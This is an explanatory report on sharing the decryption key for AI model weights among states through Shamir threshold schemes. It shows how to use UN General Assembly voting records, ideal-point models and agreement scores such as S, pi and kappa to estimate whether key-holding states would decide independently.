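# Measuring how correlated states' key-holding decisions would be, using UN voting alignment

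## Shared keys, quorums and why independence matters

Split-key custody guards something valuable so that no single party can use it alone. The owners encrypt it, divide the key into shares, give each share to a different holder, and set how many holders must cooperate before the key works. Several recent proposals for governing advanced AI would use some version of this idea, with states among the holders. The protection depends on the holders deciding independently, which cryptography cannot ensure. If twelve governments always act as two camps, the protection they provide is closer to that of two governments than of twelve. Political scientists have long measured how similarly states behave, largely from recorded votes in the United Nations General Assembly, and their measurements can be used to roughly estimate how independently a panel of key-holding states would decide.

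### Model weights, and the fear of being cut off

A current AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights, which the research organisation RAND (2024) describes as the learnable parameters that encode the model's core capabilities. Training, the process that sets the weights, is expensive. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running a finished model costs very little by comparison, so a thief who copies the weights has most of what they need to use the model, and nobody can recall the copy. The thief would also need some computing power and the model's architecture, which RAND thinks the thief might infer from the weights.

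A state that relies on a foreign model has the opposite worry, that somebody will take the model away. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter, a US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States and including Anthropic's own employees, from the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both three-day-old models for everybody, including Americans. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, while Mythos 5 returned first to approved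 US organisations.

Politicians and other prominent figures in the UK, Canada, France and the Netherlands called the episode a wake-up call, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI held GPT-5.6 to a limited preview at the government's request. The policy analyst Adam Conner argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's steps together amounted to a licensing regime, though no single step did. In *The Many Open Questions*, published on Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) noted that the government had still not published its framework for advanced models, and that it was unclear whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, foreign states could presumably hold no share of the key to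 an American model without Washington's permission.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) described the same fear seven months before the letter. In its account, states that cannot build frontier models can either adopt American or Chinese systems and risk degraded service or a complete cut-off, or hold back and fall behind. Joint custody is one possible way out, because no single government could then switch the systems off.

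### Splitting a key

The standard method comes from the cryptographer Adi Shamir. His 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret* starts from a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present. With ordinary padlocks they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's method instead uses points on a curve. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general m points determine a polynomial of degree m − 1. The key is a number D, which becomes the constant term of a polynomial whose other coefficients are random, q(x) = D + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₘ₋₁xᵐ⁻¹. Each of the n holders receives one value, from q(1) to q(n). Any m holders can combine their points to work out the curve and find its value at zero, which is D. A group with only m − 1 points learns nothing about D, because for every possible value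 of D exactly one such curve runs through their points. The arithmetic is done modulo a prime number, which makes all those values equally likely. With m = 2 and q(x) = 5 + 3x, for instance, the shares are 8, 11, 14 and so on. Any two of them are enough to recover the 5, but one alone is consistent with any value of D.

For an AI model, the holders would divide only the key, which is short. The weights take up terabytes and can stay encrypted in a data centre.

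Two other features of the scheme matter when states hold the shares. The panel can draw a new curve through the same D and issue new shares, which can't be combined with the old ones. It can also give some holders more shares than others. In Shamir's example, a company's president holds three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one. If the panel gave one state three shares, it would have to count coalitions by shares instead of by states. The rest of this report calls a state that holds a share a key-holder, and assumes that each key-holder has exactly one.

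In Shamir's example of a company that signs its cheques with a shared key, a device rebuilds the key, signs, and then destroys its temporary copy, so every cheque needs fresh consent. Model weights can work the same way if the key-holders decrypt them inside hardware that all of them trust and that erases the key afterwards. But if an unencrypted copy leaves that hardware, the key no longer matters, and a state that changes its mind has nothing left to withhold. States can therefore reverse a refusal later, but not a release of the weights.

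### How many states it takes

Under an m-of-n quorum, any m of the n key-holders can use the key together, but fewer cannot. Any n − m + 1 of them can therefore block its use by refusing to take part.

A colluding coalition is a group of key-holders large enough to use the key without the others' consent. The quorum is m, so a coalition needs at least m members.

A blocking coalition is a group large enough to stop the key being used by withholding its shares. Suppose b key-holders withhold. Then n − b shares remain, and the key stays locked if n − b is less than m, which is the same as saying that b is greater than n − m. The smallest whole number that qualifies is

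b = n − m + 1.

With n key-holders, the number needed to collude and the number needed to block always add up to n + 1, so raising one lowers the other. With twelve key-holders and a quorum of seven, seven states can collude and six can block. If the quorum rises to ten, collusion takes ten states, but any three can block. At twelve, every state has a veto. Shamir also saw this trade-off, and warned that a veto for each member "can paralyze the activities of the group".

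The running example is a panel invented for this report. Its twelve key-holders are the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Canada, Japan, China, Russia, India, Brazil, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The quorum is 8-of-12, so any five can block an action and any eight can collude to take one. The panel is useful because it mixes close allies, open rivals and states that keep some distance from both sides.

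On the panel, it takes five governments to cut everybody off, whereas in June 2026 one government's decision was enough. This makes a state that fears a cut-off safer, but its own share does not guarantee it access, because it still needs seven others to agree before the key works.

All of this assumes that each state decides independently. Suppose each of the twelve would refuse a proper request one time in five. If they decide independently, five or more refuse about 7% of the time, which is enough to block the request. If six of them always act together, with the same one-in-five chance of refusing, the panel blocks about 20% of proper requests.

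Collusion changes far more. Give each state a one-in-five chance of joining an improper release. Eight or more independent states join about once in 1,700 attempts. With six of them acting as one, it happens about once in fifteen. The quorum is the same in both cases and so is each state's individual willingness. (The one-in-five figure is made up; the size of the change is what matters.)

Shamir wrote that threshold schemes suit a group of "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests". The polynomial works just as well for a group of close friends, but it then gives outsiders very little protection.

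### Three ways independence fails

Five governments might withhold their shares together because they have similar outlooks, or the same commercial interest in keeping a model scarce. The other seven would then lose access to something they helped to pay for. The panel exists partly so that a worried minority can stop a dangerous use, so five refusals are not a fault in themselves. They are a problem when they reflect a single shared judgement, because the rule counts them as five independent ones.

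Some states may also jointly release the weights against the interests of the others. Eight key-holders with a common rival on the panel could decrypt the weights for military use, or pass copies among themselves, and the other four could not use their shares to stop them. Because an unencrypted copy cannot be recalled, this looks like a worse failure than joint refusal for most purposes, which is a reason for a high quorum, although a high quorum also makes joint refusal easier.

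The remaining possibility is that several states follow one patron's instructions, whether or not they agree with each other. A government that depends on another for its defence, loans or computing power may hand over or withhold its key share because the patron asks. The patron, which need not be on the panel itself, can use the same states to block a release one month and support one the next. This failure is also harder to predict than agreement between states with a long public record of voting alike, because a dependent state may vote as it likes on small matters and obey its patron only on the most important one.

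Some correlation is harmless. If a safety test showed that a model could help to build a biological weapon, twelve sensible governments might each review the evidence and refuse to unlock it. Their decisions would match because they had the same facts. Agreement damages the quorum when it would persist even if the facts changed.

### What has been proposed

The closest published plan is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought that its author calls work in progress. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The nine founding members would be the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. "If technically feasible", each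 founder would hold a part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. A footnote in Forethought's newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests Shamir's method or something similar.

Two-thirds of nine is six, so six founders can use the key and four can block its use. The stated purpose is to guard against defection by the United States, for example if it seized the data centres once AGI existed. The note includes the Five Eyes states partly because they already share sensitive information, but that is also a reason to doubt that they would decide separately. If those five acted together, the United States would need only one more state, and the safeguard would hold only if the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany all refused. The note gives a reason to expect resistance, which is that each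 country will fear being disempowered by the others, but it doesn't try to measure how strong that resistance would be. The draft treaty in its appendix is looser still, since it makes the release of weights a major decision requiring two-thirds of the vote share and has no clause on key shares.

Other plans for multinational development are even further from a shared key. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a US-led partnership of allies that would train a frontier model together. Users in member states would access the model over the internet, or the project would transfer it to a licensed body in a member state. A state that received a full copy would not need anyone else to co-sign its use of the model.

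Work on hardware controls is more explicit about multi-party approval, but the parties usually approve a rule rather than a set of weights. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider AI chips with an added processor that can prove or restrict what the chip does, and they discuss requiring consensus or a supermajority to change the rules. The companion *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls for authorisation by "a sufficient number of pre-specified stakeholders", without specifying how many or which ones. In one design that Aarne and Petrie describe, two rival blocs each build a security processor, every output must pass through both, and the device locks if they disagree. Countries outside both blocs can trust the result "as long as they trust the blocs not to collude", so this design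 also assumes independence, but between two parties instead of twelve.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes more direct control over the weights. Under its "model locking", chips encrypt the weights during training and an oversight body grants the decryption key. Because one body decides, the outcome depends on how that body votes internally. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues against that kind of concentration and calls for multilateral authorisation before anyone throttles chips remotely or revokes their licences, with no government in sole charge. This is a general principle, so a designer would still have to choose the key-holders and the quorum.

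Abecassis and colleagues leave the founders to decide whether their partnership would license its models, host them centrally or publish them, and they specify neither key-holders nor a quorum. But they claim in a note that member states with differing strategic interests make blanket withholding "harder to sustain", and any shared key would depend on that claim. Whether a particular set of members has interests that differ enough is an empirical question.

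### From voting records to coalition sizes

Answering it takes a chain of estimates, starting from how states have voted in the General Assembly, whom they have promised to defend and whose sanctions they have joined. The votes give a measure of alignment for each pair of states, which may be an agreement score (how often or how closely the two vote alike) or the distance between their ideal points (positions on a scale inferred from the votes). Treaties and sanctions add evidence about which states act together when doing so requires some sacrifice. The next step is to convert alignment into a pairwise correlation, ρ, which is 0 when two states' yes-or-no decisions about the key are uncorrelated and 1 when they are always the same. The correlations then give an effective number of key-holders, meaning the number of independent ones that would match the real panel on some stated property.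 The last step is to return to the coalition sizes and estimate how many separate decisions five refusals or eight consents represent. No published study appears to have completed all these steps for the key to an AI model, though political science, statistics and cryptography supply the pieces. The step from alignment to correlation is probably the weakest, because a vote on a General Assembly resolution usually has minor consequences for the government casting it, while a decision about the key could have serious ones.

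## Estimating states' positions from General Assembly votes

Each of the 193 members of the United Nations has one vote in the General Assembly. Few other records going back to 1946 show how nearly every government responded to the same proposals. The raw votes are hard to compare across years, though, because the resolutions change. Researchers usually handle this with a statistical model that gives each state a position on a line and estimates how likely a state at that position is to support a given resolution.

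### What the Assembly records

The Assembly adopts most of its resolutions without a vote. When it votes, the UN publishes each state's choice only if a member asked for a recorded vote beforehand. Otherwise it publishes just the totals. The UN Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *United Nations General Assembly resolutions* (2026) lists 20,761 resolutions up to the end of 2025. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) counts 5,620 that passed by recorded vote in regular sessions, a little over a quarter of the total. The rate is about 90 a year, according to IGCC, a research institute of the University of California.

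In a recorded vote, a state can choose yes, no or abstain. Chupilkin treats absences as missing data, not as abstentions. Votes that divide states more evenly are more informative about their positions. In December 2020 the Assembly passed a resolution on the right to food by 187 votes to 2, with the United States against. That vote sets the United States apart but barely separates the other members of the example panel from one another. A December 2024 resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space divided states much more evenly, passing by 128 votes to 50 with 8 abstentions. Chupilkin drops the 65 unanimous votes, out of 5,620, because they can't distinguish between states.

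Recorded votes therefore over-represent disagreement. This matters little for finding which states vote together when the Assembly splits, but the resulting positions can't show how often two states disagree overall. Governments at opposite ends of the line may still agree on most of what the Assembly passes by consensus.

The UN Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *United Nations General Assembly voting data* (2025) contains 916,554 individual country votes up to September 2025, but leaves out failed drafts and votes on single paragraphs. Many researchers have instead used a collection maintained by the political scientist Erik Voeten, which grew out of a 1967 study and passed through several teams. The 1946–2022 version, *United Nations General Assembly Voting Data* by Voeten, Strezhnev and Bailey, lacks failed votes, amendments and paragraph votes for its five most recent years.

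Voeten's data also has older gaps. Fjelstul, Hug and Kilby (2022), in *Decision-Making in the United Nations General Assembly*, compared its 2021 version with a dataset they had assembled from meeting records and other UN sources. They found 212 failed resolutions where Voeten had 100. For roughly two decades from the late 1970s, they found 311 paragraph votes where Voeten had 30. They also found 904 miscoded country votes in the older sources, one of which had swapped East and West Germany 25 times. Their database, UNGA-DM, now covers 1946 to 2023. According to the *United Nations General Assembly Decision-Making dataset* page, it contains more than 22,000 decisions, including those without a vote, and 1.2 million country votes.

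These gaps can change a study's conclusions. Christopher Kilby used the older data to study lending by the Asian Development Bank. He found that countries which moved towards the American position on important UN votes received more money the next year, while moving towards Japan's position had no clear effect. When Fjelstul and colleagues reran the analysis on their own data, the American effect was no longer statistically significant, but the Japanese effect was. For someone designing a custody arrangement, the paragraph votes may be the most useful addition, since a government can support a whole resolution and still vote against its one sentence on inspections.

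### From a position to a vote

Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, estimated a position for each state from 1946 to 2012 on a single line, which they interpret as its attitude to the US-led liberal order. The underlying idea comes from the study of legislatures. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, start with a voter who has a favourite policy, and who likes other policies less the further they are from it. Put the voter at θ, the outcome if the proposal passes at p, and the outcome if it fails at s. If dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance, the voter's gain from passing the proposal is

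(θ − s)² − (θ − p)² = 2(p − s)θ + s² − p².

Only the term 2(p − s)θ depends on the voter, so support changes linearly with the voter's position. The slope depends on the distance between p and s. If a proposal would change very little, all voters are nearly indifferent to it.

The UN model keeps the straight line and adds abstention as a third choice. In Chupilkin's notation, the inclination of state i to support resolution v in session t is

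Zᵢₜᵥ = βᵥθᵢₜ + εᵢₜᵥ, with εᵢₜᵥ ~ N(0, 1).

- θᵢₜ is the state's ideal point, meaning its position on the line in that session.
- βᵥ is the resolution's discrimination parameter. If it is positive, states high on the line tend to vote yes; if it is negative, they tend to vote no. If it is close to zero, a state's position makes hardly any difference to its vote.
- εᵢₜᵥ stands for everything else that affected this one vote. The model treats it as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

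Nobody observes Z itself. Each resolution also has two cutpoints, c₁ᵥ and c₂ᵥ, with c₁ᵥ the lower. A state votes no if its Z is below c₁ᵥ, abstains if it is between the two, and votes yes if it is above c₂ᵥ. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a draw from that same normal distribution is below x. Then

Pr(no) = Φ(c₁ᵥ − βᵥθᵢₜ)

Pr(abstain) = Φ(c₂ᵥ − βᵥθᵢₜ) − Φ(c₁ᵥ − βᵥθᵢₜ)

Pr(yes) = 1 − Φ(c₂ᵥ − βᵥθᵢₜ).

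An abstention counts here as halfway between a yes and a no vote. This is usually reasonable, but it would be wrong for a government that abstains because it objects to holding the debate at all.

As an illustration, take an invented resolution that condemns economic sanctions, with β = −1.5 and cutpoints at −1.5 and −0.5. The negative β means that states close to the American end of the line tend to oppose it. State B stands at 0.8, so its βθ is −1.2. Its chance of voting no is Φ(−1.5 + 1.2) = Φ(−0.3), or 38%. Its chance of voting yes is 1 − Φ(−0.5 + 1.2) = 1 − Φ(0.7), or 24%, which leaves 38% for abstaining. The same steps for two other invented states give:

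| State | Ideal point (θ) | βθ | No | Abstain | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 | 0.6 | 2% | 12% | 86% |
| B | 0.8 | −1.2 | 38% | 38% | 24% |
| C | 2.0 | −3.0 | 93% | 6% | 1% |

If β were zero and the cutpoints stayed the same, all three states would have the same 69% chance of voting yes, so their votes would carry no information about their positions.

Only the votes are known, so a researcher has to infer the ideal points and resolution parameters from them. In a year with 90 recorded votes, this means estimating 193 ideal points and 270 resolution parameters from at most 17,370 country votes. Clinton and colleagues explain that finding the ideal points would be an ordinary regression if the resolution parameters and the Z values were known, and that finding the resolution parameters would be one if the ideal points were known. A computer therefore starts with arbitrary values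 and alternates between the two steps, drawing new values at random from those that fit. After thousands of rounds, the average of a state's draws serves as its estimated position, and their spread as the uncertainty.

The votes alone don't determine the line's scale or direction, since a stretched or reversed line would fit them equally well. Chupilkin sets the average position to zero and the standard deviation to one, and puts the United States above Russia. An ideal point of 2 is therefore two standard deviations above the average, towards the American end.

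Finally, the UN model smooths positions over time, a compromise between holding each state's position fixed and estimating it from scratch every year. *Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation via Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Martin and Quinn, 2002) took this approach with justices of the US Supreme Court, assuming that each justice's position in a term comes from a normal distribution centred on their position in the term before. The UN model uses the same kind of link between sessions, so a handful of odd votes won't move a state far along the line. However, a sudden realignment, after a coup for example, may look more gradual than it was.

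### Tying the years to one scale

Smoothing alone cannot distinguish a change in a state's position from a change in the agenda. Suppose two governments vote alike on 44 of 50 resolutions, or 88%. The next year, the same 50 resolutions come back and both governments vote exactly as before, but a war has broken out and the Assembly adds 25 resolutions about it, on which they agree only 6 times. Their agreement falls to 50 of 75, or 67%. A simple agreement score, the subject of the next section, would show them drifting apart even though neither has changed its position.

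Bailey and colleagues deal with this by using resolutions that come up again in the same form. If no resolution ever did, adding 1 to every state's ideal point in 2010 and βᵥ to both cutpoints of every 2010 resolution would leave the voting probabilities unchanged. We then couldn't tell from the 2010 votes whether the whole Assembly had moved. A resolution that came up in both 2009 and 2010 rules this out, because the model gives it the same β and the same cutpoints in both years. If a state's votes on such resolutions change, the model attributes the change to the state. If they don't, the state's estimated ideal point tends to stay where it was, and the new resolutions on the war get their own parameters.

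In *The world isn't moving away from the U.S* (Good Authority, 2026), Voeten uses repeated resolutions to tell whether the United States or other countries moved. In 2025, 104 countries changed none of their votes on these resolutions, while the United States changed its vote on 12. According to Chupilkin, the 2017 study had 799 matched pairs of resolutions. Chupilkin's own automated matching treats 1,360 of the 5,555 contested resolutions as repeats.

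The method assumes that votes on identically worded resolutions are votes on the same question. This assumption can fail when circumstances change. For example, a resolution calling for a nuclear-free zone might keep its text after a country in the region tests a bomb, but governments would then be voting on a different situation. The model would wrongly record any resulting change in votes as a change in states' positions.

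### How well the estimates hold up

Before 2017, most studies measured the similarity of each pair of states directly from their votes. Bailey and colleagues instead estimate each state's position, called an ideal point. They report that ideal points separate real foreign-policy shifts from noise better than the older measures do, are less affected by changes in the UN's agenda, and allow better comparisons over time. Ideal points also correlate strongly with measures of liberalism. Using them changed the researchers' conclusions about the democratic peace, the idea that democracies rarely fight each other. These are good reasons to prefer ideal points for describing foreign policy, but they don't show whether states with similar ideal points would make the same decision about a key.

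The estimates are also reproducible, though not exactly. Chupilkin reran the analysis on an early version of the data and compared 9,116 state positions with the published ones. The correlation was 0.987, and the average difference was 0.113 standard deviations.

Changing the underlying data makes more difference. The *Online Supplementary Material to Decision-Making in the United Nations General Assembly* describes a rerun of Bailey and colleagues' code on the UNGA-DM votes, using their list of repeated resolutions, which they had compiled with plagiarism-detection software. Within each session the old and new positions correlate almost perfectly, but their levels differ by about 1.1 in the first session and by between 0.12 and 0.18 in sessions 61 to 74. In those later sessions all states shift by roughly the same amount, so the distances between states, which matter far more for key custody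 than the levels, change little.

The same supplement also re-estimates how much the distance between the United States and other Western countries grew during Donald Trump's first term. An earlier study had found an increase of 0.141, but with UNGA-DM votes the increase was only 0.050 and barely significant. Some of the discrepancy may come from the computation, because the simulations on the new data showed no sign of converging on a stable answer. Whatever the cause, small movements among allies are much less certain than the large gap between rivals.

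### Where the example panel stands

The most recent estimates for some of the panel's members come from Chupilkin's study of AI systems, which runs to 2025. Chupilkin asked four systems to vote on the text of every contested resolution and treated them as extra states in the Assembly. The study plots the five permanent members of the Security Council on a chart. Its text also gives each AI system's average position for 2001–2025 and its average distance from particular states, from which those states' averages can be calculated. GPT-5, for example, averages −0.167 and is 2.411 away from the United States, which puts the United States at 2.24. The other three systems' figures give the same result.

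Russia's estimated position is between 0.06 and 0.08, about 2.2 standard deviations from the United States. France is between 0.38 and 1.19, and the United Kingdom is above 0.24. China appears to be lower than Russia, since GPT-5's position falls inside the range of the five permanent members. This order fits the usual picture of these governments, but France is strikingly far from the United States. France is closer to Russia than to the United States across nearly all of its range, and at the top of that range it is about equally far from both, roughly 1.05 from the United States and 1.12 from Russia.

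The uncertainty in these averages is hard to estimate. They typically change by 0.1 to 0.2 when somebody repeats the work, which is a fair guide to their error. By that standard, the gap between the United States and Russia is large enough to be reliable, but a difference of 0.1 between two members of the panel means very little. Averaging over 25 years also obscures current positions, and it understates how far the United States now stands from the others after its sharp move in 2025.

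A designer would take the positions of Germany, Canada, Japan, India, Brazil, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates from Voeten's public database, which now has estimates for each calendar year through 2024. One set of estimates uses final votes on resolutions, and another uses all votes, including those on paragraphs and amendments. The two sets correlate at about 0.98. The set that uses all votes should be more precise, but in some years a single issue, such as the war in Gaza, accounts for a very large share of those votes.

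### What a single line leaves out

Foreign policy has more than one dimension. The model can include a second by giving each state two positions and each resolution two discrimination parameters, so that β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ replaces βθ. The extra complexity is justified only if the second dimension has a stable enough meaning.

Bailey and Voeten (2018), in *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting*, found that conflict between the richer North and the poorer South formed a stable second dimension from the mid-1960s to the mid-1980s. They attribute much of it to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of states that joined neither Cold War camp, and the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, both of which had the power to put their own concerns on the agenda. In that period, two states could be equally close to the United States on the main dimension and still disagree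 over aid and trade. Before and after, a second dimension was sometimes important, but its content kept changing and was hard to interpret. Bailey and Voeten conclude that using only one dimension loses little in most applications, and they illustrate this by relating changes in ideal points to military disputes between states.

A single overall scale may suit key custody less well than it suits most applications. Bailey and Voeten suggest that researchers interested in arms control, human rights or the Middle East might do better with estimates made for those topics, and a decision about releasing a powerful AI model is probably closer to arms control than to the Assembly's average business. Chupilkin similarly notes that an actor could be close to Russia on the overall scale and still disagree sharply with it about Ukraine or information security. If two panel members have the same ideal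 point but disagree on one subject, that disagreement appears only as noise in a one-dimensional estimate.

A designer could re-estimate the positions from a subset of votes, such as those on arms control. *United Nations General Assembly Resolutions* (Voelsen, Bochtler and Majewski, 2025) sorts the resolutions of sessions 49 to 79 by issue, which makes the selection easier. But this leaves few votes. If a fifth of a year's 90 recorded votes dealt with arms control, the estimate would rest on 18 votes. Pooling several years would add more but hide any recent change.

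### The assumption that states vote independently

A bigger problem for estimating whether key-holders would act together is that the model assumes each state votes independently once the states' positions and the resolution's parameters are fixed. Clinton and colleagues state this assumption for their legislative model, in which the random terms are independent across voters and votes. The probability of a whole set of votes is then the product of the individual probabilities.

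In the sanctions example, state B had a 38% chance of voting no and state C a 93% chance. The model multiplies these and gives a 36% chance that both vote no. If B's delegation had orders to copy C, the chance would be 93%, even with the same positions and the same resolution. Under the model, two states vote alike only because they have similar positions or because the resolution appeals to nearly everyone. It has no term for instructions from a patron, side payments, or a small delegation that copies a neighbour because it has no view of its own.

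There is some evidence of side payments. Fjelstul and colleagues reran another of Kilby's studies and confirmed that countries which vote with the United States on the issues Washington cares about tend to get World Bank loans approved faster. This does not prove faster approval changed any votes, since the United States may favour governments that already agree with it.

The assumption does more damage when the influence is irregular. A state that follows its patron on every vote will end up next to the patron on the line. Its position won't show whether it obeys or agrees, but will correctly show that the two vote together. Martin and Quinn similarly warn that their estimates of judges' positions may reflect strategy as well as sincere belief. A state that obeys its patron only on the most important matters is much harder to detect, because its many ordinary votes determine its ideal point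 and the model treats the few obedient ones as chance.

To build influence into the model, Clinton and colleagues suggest making one voter's preferences depend on another's preferences or votes, which would cover vote trading and copying. For the UN, the researcher would have to specify who might be following whom among 193 states, which form 18,528 pairs, compared with 66 for a panel of twelve. An easier check is to compare each state's actual votes with the model's predictions and look for pairs of states that repeatedly depart from them in the same direction. If India and Brazil did so, for example, their decisions would be more closely linked than their ideal points imply, and the designer would have to add that extra link when converting positions into a correlation.

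## Agreement scores and the detection of voting blocs

A designer can also compare two states' votes directly, without the model. For each of the panel's 66 pairs, the designer counts how often the two states voted the same way on resolutions where both voted. The choice of agreement score can determine whether two states appear closely aligned or unrelated.

### Counting matching votes

In an invented record of ten votes, states X and Y both vote yes on the first seven resolutions. On the eighth, X votes yes and Y votes no. On the ninth, X votes no and Y votes yes. On the tenth, X abstains and Y votes yes. They cast the same vote seven times out of ten, so their raw agreement rate is 70%.

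The raw rate counts a yes and an abstention as a full disagreement, which seems harsh. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Voting Practices in the United Nations for 2024* (2025) gives half a point when only one of the two states abstains, partly because persuading a government to abstain can take diplomatic effort. With this scoring, X and Y agree 75% of the time. Absences also get half a point, which produces odd results. Venezuela and Afghanistan could not vote in 2024 because they owed the UN money, yet both scored 51% agreement with the United States, above the average of 46%.

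The most widely used score in international relations is S, which the political scientists Curtis Signorino and Jeffrey Ritter proposed in 1999. Code a no as 1, an abstention as 2 and a yes as 3. If xₗ and yₗ are the two states' votes on resolution l, and there are r resolutions, their average disagreement is

D₀ = (1/r) Σ |xₗ − yₗ| / 2,

and the score is

S = 1 − 2D₀.

S is 1 for states that always vote alike and −1 for states that always oppose each other. For X and Y, the differences add up to 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so D₀ is 5/20 = 0.25 and S is 0.5. S is the half-point agreement rate rescaled to run from −1 to 1, except in how it treats absences.

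The State Department's figures cover every member of the example panel, though only in relation to the United States:

| Agreement with the United States, 2024 | Recorded votes | With consensus decisions added |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 77% | 94% |
| Canada | 74% | 93% |
| France | 72% | 92% |
| Germany | 72% | 92% |
| Japan | 66% | 90% |
| India | 40% | 83% |
| South Africa | 37% | 82% |
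| Brazil | 36% | 82% |
| United Arab Emirates | 35% | 82% |
| China | 32% | 81% |
| Russia | 28% | 80% |

On recorded votes, a 26-point gap between Japan and India separates the five American allies from the other states. Britain's score converts to an S of 0.54 and Russia's to −0.44. The table can't show whether Brazil and South Africa vote with each other, so a designer would have to calculate the other 55 pairs from UN data.

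Agreement scores also depend heavily on the subject of the votes. Resolutions about Israel made up about 16% of the recorded votes, and France and Russia each agreed with the United States on those only 13% of the time.

### Correcting for chance

Two governments that vote yes on nearly everything will match most of the time, even if they decide independently. Häge (2011), in *Choice or Circumstance?*, objected that S ignores this. In effect, S compares the observed disagreement with a chance level of 0.5, which assumes that each state chooses yes or no by coin toss and never abstains. But in 2024, the average member voted against only 8% of the resolutions that came to a vote.

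Häge proposed two older measures instead, Scott's π (unrelated to the number) and Cohen's κ. Both have the form

1 − D₀/Dₑ,

where Dₑ is the disagreement we would expect if the two states voted independently but kept their usual habits. A score of 0 means that they agree no more than chance would predict, and a negative score means that they agree less. S has the same form with Dₑ fixed at 0.5. The two measures differ in how they estimate the habits. π pools the two states' votes and assumes that both share the resulting average, while κ uses each state's own record.

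For X and Y, the pooled record has 17 yes votes, one abstention and two no votes, or 85%, 5% and 10%. Two independent voters with these habits would land on opposite sides with probability 2 × 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.17. Exactly one of them would abstain with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, which counts half. Dₑ is therefore 0.17 + 0.0475 = 0.2175, and

π = 1 − 0.25/0.2175 = −0.15.

Calculating κ requires Dₑ, the disagreement expected if X and Y voted independently. X votes yes 80% of the time, abstains 10% and votes no 10%, while Y votes yes 90% of the time and no 10%. The chance of opposite votes is therefore 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.17. The chance that X abstains while Y doesn't is 0.1, which again counts half, so Dₑ = 0.17 + 0.05 = 0.22. With an observed disagreement of 0.25, κ = 1 − 0.25/0.22 = −0.14.

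So the score falls from 0.5 to slightly below zero, which makes sense because X and Y never depart from yes on the same resolution. If both states instead voted no on three of the seven matching votes, S would still be 0.5, but π and κ would both rise to 0.49, since shared refusals are much harder to attribute to habit. The difference between the two records matters a lot to a designer worried about joint refusal, but S doesn't reflect it.

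The correction also changes research findings. Häge reran a 2007 study of war by the political scientist Erik Gartzke, changing only the similarity score. With S, states that voted alike appeared more likely to go to war with each other. This implausible effect disappeared with π or κ, and Gartzke's main claim, that democracy adds little once economic factors are in the model, was supported again. In alliance data, Cold War Britain appeared about as close to the Soviet Union as to the United States when measured with S, but not with π or κ. S is also sensitive to missing votes. The *Online Supplementary Material to Decision-Making in the United Nations General Assembly* reports another rerun of Gartzke's work, in which the association between S and conflict fell to a third of its earlier size when the researchers used fuller voting records.

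Häge preferred π for UN votes. Voting one way is about as easy for a state as voting another, so if one state casts more "no" votes than another, that probably reflects a real difference in policy. Five years later, Häge and Hug (2016), in *Consensus Decisions and Similarity Measures in International Organizations*, chose κ because how often a state votes "no" depends heavily on which subjects happen to be on the agenda.

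κ seems the better choice for key custody because it comes closer to isolating how strongly states' refusals are correlated. A panel calculation needs this separately from each state's own tendency to refuse. When there are only two options and both states say yes equally often, κ equals the correlation coefficient.

### Resolutions that pass without a vote

All these scores usually leave out the resolutions that the Assembly adopts by consensus, which made up 247 of the 342 resolutions in 2024. Häge and Hug found that the share of resolutions that came to a recorded vote varied between about 10% and nearly 50% from 1945 to 2011, so the usual scores left out between half and nine-tenths of the Assembly's decisions.

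They use an invented voting record to show why the variation matters. The United States and the Soviet Union each vote on ten resolutions a year, and each votes the same way in the second year as in the first. Two of the ten resolutions pass by consensus in the first year and four in the second, because other states have stopped objecting. American–Soviet disagreement is 0.40 in both years if every resolution is included, but it rises from 0.50 to 0.67 if the consensus decisions are excluded.

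Häge and Hug therefore count a consensus decision as a yes from every member. Adding 20 of them to the original record of X and Y gives the last row below:

| Record of X and Y | Raw agreement | S | π | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten recorded votes, mostly yes | 70% | 0.50 | −0.15 | −0.14 |
| Ten recorded votes, with three shared refusals | 70% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| First record plus 20 consensus decisions | 90% | 0.83 | −0.05 | −0.04 |

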